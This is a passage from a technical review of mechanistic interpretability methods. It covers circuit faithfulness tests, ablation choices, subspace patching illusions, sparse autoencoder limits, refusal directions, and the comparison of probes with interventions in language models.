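- **Independence:** after the circuit is removed, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should usually do more damage than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

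| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The synthetic circuits passed all six of their tests, while the circuits from trained models passed 3 of 12.

No trained circuit passed the equivalence test, but the test doesn't measure how large the differences are. A circuit fails if it scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt, but can pass if it scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half. Failing shows that the circuit doesn't reproduce the model exactly, though it may still come close.

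The independence test is a more direct check for a bypass, because it measures what the network can do without the circuit. But a circuit could fail this test even if there is no bypass. The corrupted prompts change only a few key words in the original sentence. If some sentences are easier than others, both sets of scores may rise and fall together even when all information about the key words passes through the circuit.

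Failing minimality only means that the circuit contains unnecessary connections, so it does not count against complete mediation. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness.

A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the test detects no significant problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss real problems, so a pass is weaker evidence than it may seem.

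Their easier tests showed that the circuits are far from arbitrary. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than most random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model.

However, replacing the activations of either of these two circuits with those from corrupted prompts did more damage than replacing the whole network's. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found the same pattern for the IOI heads. If the circuit were a complete mediator, replacing it would do the same damage as replacing the whole network. The extra damage means the rest of the network also responds to the prompt, which counts against complete mediation.

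### How the score depends on the replacement

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then varied the procedure for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had originally measured this circuit's faithfulness at 87% of the model's margin between the two names. In that test, they replaced heads outside the circuit with average activations, and also replaced the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit does not use them.

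| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace individual connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from single prompts instead of averages | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ignore token positions when deciding what to replace | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Test only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
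| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of dividing the average margins | Higher |

The change from heads to connections matters most for the circuit claim. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, but keeping a whole head also keeps links to other circuit heads, including links their diagram leaves out. When Miller and colleagues kept only the stated connections at the stated positions, the median score rose well above 100%, which is as much a failure to reproduce the model as a score below 100%. The isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, so something outside the circuit normally reduces the margin.

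Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. The same circuit can therefore appear to fall short of the model or exceed it, depending on how the results are averaged.

Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts gave scores in the tens of thousands of percent. These extremes can occur when the model's own margin is close to zero. But the spread within the middle half suggests that the circuit matches the model better on average than on individual prompts.

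Miller and colleagues also found a real example of the missing constant. A Tracr network that calculates the proportion of preceding characters that are "x" has a connection that carries only token positions. These are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves them intact, but zero ablation destroys them. An earlier benchmark had used resampling to search for circuits, then scored the results against ground-truth circuits that assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues corrected the ground truth for this network and one other, all three search methods found the right circuits.

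They conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the task's definition. Zero ablation of the rest of GPT-2 tests whether the IOI circuit can make the model output a name and also select the right one. Mean ablation over similar sentences tests only whether it can select the right name. A circuit may completely mediate which name the model outputs without mediating whether it outputs a name at all.

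### Circuits in weight-sparse models

One response to these problems is to train networks whose circuits are easier to isolate. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model had to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, that could still reach a loss of 0.15 when all other nodes were fixed at their average activation over the training text. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss.

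The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

A circuit for closing nested lists measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from open brackets over the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model did make mistakes on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the test did not involve replacing any part of the model.

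Even so, Gao and colleagues state that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. To test the first requirement, they allowed each node in a circuit to take only two values. The circuits still worked on some tasks but not on others. In early tests, they found the second requirement much harder to meet than mean ablation.

They defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should usually hurt a circuit's performance, and so are unlikely to make it look better than it is. They also removed the circuits from the models, which severely damaged performance on the tasks.

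The pruning procedure is lenient in two other ways. It optimizes for task performance rather than agreement with the full model, so a circuit could succeed where the model fails. After pruning, Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the circuit's logits because its raw outputs are often badly calibrated. They say they are unsure whether this step is justified in general.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so the approach does not yet extend to the largest systems. Researchers who study production models often use attribution graphs instead, which trace how learned features influence one another on a single prompt. Gao and colleagues criticise a prominent 2025 version for not fully explaining where attention heads attend. If an analysis takes these attention patterns as given, a change of prompt can alter the patterns, and thus the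 output, without acting through the features in the graph. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still lists evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

### Can faithfulness prefer the worse circuit?

An imperfect faithfulness score could still be useful for choosing between circuits. Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. Their faithfulness score measures how close a circuit's output probabilities are to the model's on 100 prompts. They checked its rankings against the share of answers that match the model's, the measure from the start of this section, on 100 other prompts. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score has fewer matching answers.

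They ran four automated search methods 30 times each on the IOI, greater-than, acronym and docstring tasks. With signals from other prompts as replacements, the results were:

| Search method | How it chooses connections | Misranked pairs | Average loss from following faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates their effects from gradients | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | Averages gradients over several steps between prompts | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
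| ACDC | Tests and removes them one at a time | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | Learns which ones to keep | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

Misranking was more common with other replacements, at 19–46% for averages and 38–44% for zeros.

Geng and colleagues attribute much of this to context distortion. When researchers replace the signals outside a circuit, its components receive unusual inputs and compute different activations than they do in the intact model. A circuit can then score well because it works well with the replaced signals, even if it reproduces the model's normal behaviour less well. The missing supplier in the second tiny network is an extreme case of this.

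However, the losses in the table are small. For a task with one answer, 100 prompts with three replacement prompts each give 300 answers, so one percentage point is three answers. Some misranked pairs are probably equally good circuits separated by chance, which confidence intervals like Asiaee's are designed to address.

Context distortion also affects the yardstick, because Geng and colleagues count matching answers while the signals outside the circuit are still replaced. In the comparisons above, faithfulness and the yardstick use the same kind of replacement but different prompts. Faithfulness uses the full set of probabilities, while the yardstick uses only the final answer. Two sensible measures can disagree about which of two similar circuits is better. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

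Networks with known mechanisms provide clearer evidence. On one InterpBench task, the known circuit matched the model on 99.89% of answers. Geng and colleagues compared it with versions that had some connections swapped for others. With zero ablation, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 71.7% of comparisons, and it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. With resampling, which uses signals from other prompts, this happened in only 1.1% of comparisons, and the average gap was 0.07 points. Since the known circuit works under resampling, its failure under zero ablation reflects a problem with the test.

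To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs from the search results, including some from InterpBench. In each pair, faithfulness had ranked the worse circuit higher on both sets of prompts, and the gap between the circuits was at least half a percentage point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, made faithfulness rank the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals, typically those entering a single component, was enough.

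The experiment shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit looks better. But the researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and needed only one to work, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how often a typical restoration succeeds.

It also doesn't show how often a low score comes from context distortion and how often from a bypass. Geng and colleagues note that a restored signal may give the circuit information it could not have computed itself. If that signal normally carries part of the prompt's effect around the circuit, restoring it hides a real failure of complete mediation.

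### Different circuits for the same behaviour

More than one circuit can pass the isolation test for the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found multiple circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and sometimes several interpretations of a single circuit.

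If two such circuits share no components, neither can be a complete mediator. When researchers isolate one, the other's activations no longer depend on the current prompt, yet the behaviour survives, so the prompt's effect can bypass the other circuit, as in the redundant network above. This conclusion does not follow if the circuits overlap, because the shared components might carry the whole effect.

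In larger models, researchers can't check every circuit, but they can test whether their methods keep finding the same one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) repeats gradient-based searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. It measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

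| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Answers that differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| The examples, redrawn at random from one dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| The dataset, newly generated for the same task | 0.790 | 30% |
| The wording of the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of removing a connection typically varied between prompts by about half its average size, and the gradient-based estimates varied more.

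Changing the search settings could produce almost entirely different circuits, but many of these reproduced the model's behavior poorly. On the IOI task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, they had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable results do not prove that several valid circuits exist, because small samples and approximation errors can also cause instability. Instability alone is therefore evidence against the search method rather than against complete mediation.

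Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices at once on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, including the search method, the ablation and the score. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. Half of the pairs of these circuits overlapped by 4% or less. Mahale also described each circuit briefly by its size and the layers that contained most of it, and these descriptions differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common description placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers.

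Much of this disagreement was about size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the description, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections, compared with 963 in the version of the published IOI circuit that Geng and colleagues tested. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, no better than guessing between two names, so disagreement among them is little evidence of how the model does the task.

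Mahale also considers a more favourable explanation for the low overlap, which is that the circuits carry out the same computation with different structures. Bayat Makou and colleagues found in 2026 that this can happen. If it were happening here, the circuits should tend to make mistakes on the same prompts. Mahale found almost no such tendency at any size, even among the largest circuits, which were right up to 95% of the time. GPT-2 small itself gets nearly all IOI prompts right, so when a circuit gets one wrong, either it lacks something the model uses on that prompt or the replaced signals disrupted it.

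## Do claims that one direction or feature carries a behaviour hold up?

Tests often support the claim that one direction or feature influences a behaviour, but much less often the claim that the prompt's whole effect on the behaviour passes through it. Editing a direction can change what a model does even if most of the prompt's effect normally bypasses that direction. Some edits work through a pathway that ordinary prompts never use.

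### How a direction becomes the proposed mediator

The simplest way to find a candidate direction is the difference in means. Researchers average the residual stream over prompts that produce a behaviour, do the same for prompts that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains a direction so that swapping the activation along it between two prompts changes the output as intended. Sparse autoencoders supply thousands of candidates at once by breaking activations into features, each with its own direction.

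Researchers then edit the activation along the candidate direction and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the direction influences the behaviour. Doan and colleagues used steering scores to show this kind of influence for their masks. Even when edits can both strengthen and weaken the behaviour, they don't establish that the direction completely mediates it.

Suppose a model replies formally whenever a + b exceeds 1.2, where a and b are its activations along two perpendicular directions. Both are 1 on a formal prompt and 0 on a casual one. Setting a to zero on a formal prompt leaves a total of 1, so the reply becomes casual. Adding 1.4 to a on a casual prompt makes the reply formal. But b also passes both tests, as does every direction between the two. A researcher who concluded from these tests that a is necessary and sufficient for formality could conclude the same about any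 of these directions.

On a formal prompt, a has the value 1. Raising a only to 1 on the casual prompt leaves the reply casual, because each direction carries half the signal. The earlier test succeeded because it used a larger value than any prompt produces.

### The subspace patching illusion

A direction can also change the output when edited despite carrying none of the prompt's normal effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this happens when researchers patch along a single direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and p is how far each prompt's activation extends along it, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives:

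$$\text{patched activation} = \text{activation}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

Everything perpendicular to v keeps its value from prompt B. Now take an activation with two coordinates, (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, and let the output equal the second coordinate. The first coordinate distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is 0 on both prompts. Patching from A into B gives:

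| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch changes the output. The two prompts differ along the diagonal because of the first coordinate, and the patch converts part of that difference into a change in the second coordinate. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like the first coordinate "causally disconnected" and one like the second "dormant". A search such as DAS rewards any patch that changes the output, so it can easily find a direction that mixes the two.

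Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The information that the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers is mainly whether to avoid the first or the second name in the sentence. They used DAS to look for a direction that carries this information at the last token, both in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. Its 3,072 neurons produce only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect on the rest of the model.

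The researchers patched between sentences with the two names in opposite order, which should make the model choose the wrong name. As with Ahmad and colleagues' swaps, 100% means that the patch eliminates the right name's margin, and a complete mediator would reach 200%:

| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
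| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation at the last token | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on activity that cannot reach the output by itself, and patching all the neurons makes the model slightly better at choosing the right name. The residual-stream direction does not have this problem. Every part of the residual stream connects to at least one later component, so for the residual-stream column Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the three name movers do not use to compute where to attend.

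The residual-stream direction is a good candidate for a mediator, though not a complete one. Patching it made the model choose the wrong name in 74.8% of cases, and the 140.7% effect is well short of a full reversal. This may be partly because the S-inhibition heads also send information other than name position.

The MLP could instead contain two real mediators that cancel out. In the two-coordinate example, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes the output by −1, so the two diagonals have opposite effects that sum to zero whenever the whole activation changes. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely in GPT-2. They argue that such a direction probably exists in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and that it would be surprising if all those MLPs contributed to the task. They even found such a direction with a stronger effect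 after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

Makelov and colleagues also trained directions that, when patched, made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". These patches stopped working without their disconnected part. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one MLP's weights, can succeed in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. They show that ROME's edits are often close to a patch along one direction.

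### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

The group that developed DAS rejected the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, begin with a toy network from the original paper. It has three hidden units and copies its input x:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Makelov and colleagues treated h₃ as the unit that carries the signal and an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ as illusory. Patching along either direction from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5.

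But h₃ fails the test applied to GPT-2's MLP. Lowering h₂ by 1 while raising h₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so the direction of h₃ has a disconnected part. Without that part, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of its original effect. Without its own disconnected part, the supposedly illusory direction raises the output to 2.6, or 40%, so the test favours the wrong direction in this network.

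Wu and colleagues argue that a direction that represents a concept well will often lie partly in disconnected dimensions, because nothing forces a network's natural activations to avoid them. In their view, Makelov and colleagues had discovered a fact about how networks distribute information across neurons rather than an illusion.

They also object to the evidence from trained models. The patch in the MLP had a 46.7% effect but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, removes about half the margin without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure on the grounds that several components often contribute to the same signal, so three effects of this size could together change the answer.

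The objection to the factual experiments is stronger because each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return the other prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues say researchers should train on many examples and test on new ones. Makelov and colleagues did this in the IOI experiment, where the test sentences used different names and templates.

The two groups largely agree on whether the MLP direction is a mediator. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found that patching produced the intended answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream but only 4% in the MLP. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure.

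Their toy example shows that a direction is not necessarily illusory just because its effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed. Patching the whole component avoids this weakness. It correctly changes the toy network's output from 1 to 5, whereas in GPT-2's MLP it gives −8%. This check could still miss a mediator if parts of the component cancel out, but then the component as a whole doesn't carry the prompt's effect.

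The new experiments are also evidence against a single head mediating name position. DAS directions in individual layer 8 heads never produced the intended answer. The two most important heads, 8.6 and 8.10, together produced it less than 20% of the time, and the success rate rose as Wu and colleagues added more heads.

### Edits that move activations outside their normal range

In the two-coordinate example, the patched activation (0, 1) matches neither prompt's natural activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is hard to avoid. If natural activations fill a disc, taking one coordinate from each of two activations can give a point 1.41 times as far from the centre as the edge is. Every shape they consider, except a box aligned with the coordinates, has some swap that produces a point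 outside it.

They also tested three common methods on trained models: adding a difference in means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping directions found by a version of DAS. All three measurably shifted activations away from their natural distribution. Some published experiments go further and multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

An unnatural activation is often harmless, for example when later layers ignore the unusual part. It is misleading when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays off for natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations and three units, where the network chooses class A if any unit is on. One unit turns on only when

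$$h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4 > 0$$

No natural example of either class satisfies this. One example of class B has activations (0, 0, 1, 0), and the average difference between classes A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding the difference gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the sum is 0.5. The network now outputs class A, but only because of a unit that it never uses to identify class A. When Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest blend of natural class A activations, the unit turns off and the patch no longer changes the output.

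Success rates can't reveal this problem, because the patch appears to work perfectly. On the other class B example, the same patch does work through a unit that class A examples normally use. *Position* uses the term "pathway exclusivity" for the assumption that a patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits.

An unnatural activation can also change behaviour in some contexts but not others, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing each edit in many contexts. They also tried to prevent unnatural activations by training DAS to keep each patched activation close to the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the gap between patched and natural activations without lowering accuracy. In a small synthetic task, it also helped the directions work on classes not used to find them. But the remaining gap may activate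 a hidden pathway, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful differences from harmless ones.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder splits each activation into two parts:

activation = sum of active features + reconstruction error

The error still depends on the prompt, so the prompt can affect the output through the error without going through any feature. Removing the error blocks this path but changes the model under study.

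The usual measure of reconstruction can make a sparse autoencoder's error look much smaller than it is. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to a few extremely large activation values, which put 70–99.9% of the variance along a single direction in the middle layers of the ten language models they studied. An autoencoder can score highly by reproducing that direction almost perfectly while missing much of the rest.

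Autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across models, the share missed outside that direction was 12–33%. Handling the dominant direction separately reduced this share by about a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models. The distortion was small in several published collections of autoencoders, partly because their developers had rescaled the activations first.

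Some of the reconstruction error comes from using one autoencoder for every kind of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on a single domain explained about 15–20% more variance than general ones from the Gemma Scope collection.

Later layers may not use the variance that a reconstruction misses, so a more relevant measure is how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared this with replacing the activation by its average in GPT-2 small. The reconstruction avoided 87.6% of the damage to prediction that the average caused when the autoencoder had 768 features, and 97.0% when it had 98,304. These percentages are averages over ordinary text, so they could hide a large loss for one particular behaviour.

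### Missing and unstable features

The features also depend on the size of the autoencoder. Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 features, both trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They counted a feature in the larger one as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller one. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) One new feature responded to the phrase "make sure", for which the smaller autoencoder had no counterpart.

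*Position* puts the missing share at about one-third, and Bussmann and Leask's earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), gives 35%. However, the counts in the post are 657 out of 1,536, or 43%. Adding these features to the smaller autoencoder one at a time reduced its error in 628 of the 657 cases, which is good evidence that they contain information it lacked. Both autoencoders are very small, so the share could differ for larger ones.

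The features of a larger autoencoder may be combinations of simpler ones, so they aren't necessarily better mediators. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. If editing the Einstein feature changes an answer, any of these parts might be responsible.

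The features that seem most important can be products of one autoencoder's training run. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much ablating each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an autoencoder trained from a different random start. Several features together reproduced the activation's dominant direction, and their contributions outside it cancelled out. When one of these features was ablated, the remaining contributions no longer cancelled. In four models, removing only the feature's contribution outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the damage. Most of the measured effect therefore came from how the autoencoder had divided up the activation.

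Delisle and Tan also tested features on a harmless behaviour, choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject of a sentence. They selected five features from the 50 most important and patched them from a sentence whose subject had a different number. The patch had to change the verb in this case but leave it alone when only another noun had changed. The success rates were:

| Model | Original ranking | Ranking without features aligned with the dominant direction |
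|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64–65% | 64–65% |

None of these sets comes close to complete mediation. The researchers drew them from features that matter for text in general, so features chosen specifically for agreement might do better. However, the core neurons that Ahmad and colleagues chose for true-or-false verdicts were also far from complete mediators.

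### One refusal direction or several?

Refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests, is the best-known behaviour that researchers have attributed to a single direction. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), found a difference-in-means direction in each model they studied and called it "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". They based this on edits that reduced refusal and edits that increased it, which together are better evidence than either alone. But the formality example shows that a direction can pass both kinds of test while carrying only half of the signal.

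Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that many directions influence refusal. Some form cones, regions in which every direction has this influence. The directions between a and b in the formality example also form a simple cone.

Even when a whole cone of directions passes the tests, one direction may still completely mediate the behaviour. In the formality example, the output depends only on a + b, so the diagonal between a and b carries the whole signal, even though many other directions also pass. The difference in means points along this diagonal. To show that the diagonal is not a complete mediator, a researcher would have to hold the activation along it fixed and show that another difference between the prompts still changes the reply.

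Finding a second refusal direction perpendicular to the first does not establish a second mechanism. A later layer might convert activity along the second direction into activity along the first, which could then still carry the whole effect. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that editing the others does not affect, even through nonlinear effects in later layers. They report several such directions and conclude that more than one mechanism drives refusal.

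This is strong evidence that refusal has more than one possible cause inside the model. It does not show that ordinary prompts use all of these causes, because an optimised direction might affect behaviour only when someone edits the activations along it. Showing that would also require evidence that activations along each direction differ between natural prompts the model refuses and those it answers, and that swaps of natural size change the response.

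*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses natural differences between prompts to compare 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety, for lack of ability, and because the request is unclear. Each category had its own direction, and related categories tended to have similar ones. Steering along any of these directions had much the same effect on how readily the model refused, which is consistent with a shared mechanism. But ablation left several refusal components in place, which is evidence against any single direction fully mediating refusal.

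The paper used sparse autoencoders to explain this pattern and found that the different kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while other features shape the style of each kind. One direction might therefore come close to mediating whether a model refuses without mediating how it words the refusal.

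## How can a claim about activations be tested against direct interventions?

LaLonde tested non-experimental methods against a randomised control group. Researchers can test a claim about an activation in the same way, using a direct intervention in place of the control group. Several studies of neural networks have made similar comparisons and found agreement ranging from nearly perfect to none.

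### Probes compared with removing the information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, studied BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They trained probes to read six grammatical properties from the activations that feed BERT's word predictions. To remove a property, they found a direction that predicts it, deleted that direction, and repeated this until a linear classifier could do little better than always guessing the most common label. If BERT was using the property, removing it should make the word predictions worse. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

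| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removing the property | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

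Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases, but removing this information did not lower word accuracy. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the word accuracy left after removal was about 0.09. This is weak evidence by itself, because a rank correlation across only six properties must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

Given the last column, the largest drop in the table is weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Removing them meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. The results also depended on whether BERT could see the word it was predicting, as it could in the table. When the word was hidden, removing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy, by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points.

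In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's activations into 16,384 sparse autoencoder features and ranked these once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and once by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to a small change in the feature. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.10.

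They then removed sets of features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 such features flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap was narrower on statements not used in the ranking, at 12% against 8.5%.

Part of the disagreement arose because the probe's ranking ignored how active each feature was. Intervening on features selected with activity taken into account flipped 17.6% of answers. Better use of ordinary runs can therefore improve a prediction, but an intervention was needed to show the improvement.

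Other comparisons point the same way:

- *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that told two tasks apart perfectly at all 32 layers of the model Chameleon-7B, whereas the effect of interventions was concentrated around layer 5.
- *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.
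- *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared three correlational measures of faithful reasoning with a causal one, in five models and on three sets of questions. The average rank correlations lay between 0.00 and 0.22.

Interventions can also support only part of a claim about activations. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) identified features in GPT-2 that were active when a particular name was the right answer to an IOI prompt. Ablating one feature lowered the margin by 0.67 logits on prompts with that name and had almost no effect on others, consistent with the features' activations in ordinary runs. But the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly when fifteen features were ablated together, so the features contribute to the behaviour but aren't necessary for it.

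These studies compare unlike quantities, such as a probe's accuracy and a drop in performance, so at best they can show that two rankings agree. LaLonde compared quantities that were both in dollars. Tang and colleagues came closer to this by measuring how well a model's reports tracked a neuron's value, first with natural values and then with values set by hand. They point out that a model could also do well only on the values set by hand, by detecting that something is unusual. A benchmark intervention should therefore include values that the component takes naturally.

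### When two interventions disagree

An intervention is a good benchmark for a claim only if it tests the same thing the claim is about. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two interventions that researchers had treated as testing the same thing. The first, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that adds random noise to the words that name a subject, such as "The Space Needle", then restores the clean activations in a few layers and measures how far the probability of the right answer ("Seattle") recovers. The second edits the weights of an MLP so that the model gives a new, false answer. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, editing should work best there.

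For 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of ROME's edits was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score at layer 6 was 99%, which left few failures to predict. But this ceiling can't explain the whole result. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

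An edit in one layer may override information that the model normally picks up in other layers. If so, tracing would show where the information is during a normal run, while editing would show where a change can override it. A successful edit is therefore a poor test of mediation. The benchmark has to change the activation the claim is about, using the same kind of prompt and the same outcome measure.

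### Fast estimates compared with exact patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a very small change in each activation:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \text{gradient} \times (\text{activation on the other prompt} - \text{activation on this prompt})$$

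Estimating a patch's effect by extending a straight line from the starting point goes wrong when the response curves. Suppose a patch of strength t changes the output by 2t − t². The slope at t = 0 is 2, so the estimate for a full patch (t = 1) is 2, but the real effect is 1.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two methods on the connections of a language model and found an error of about this size, with real effects typically about half the estimates. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) repeated the comparison in two models that control robots, with very different results.

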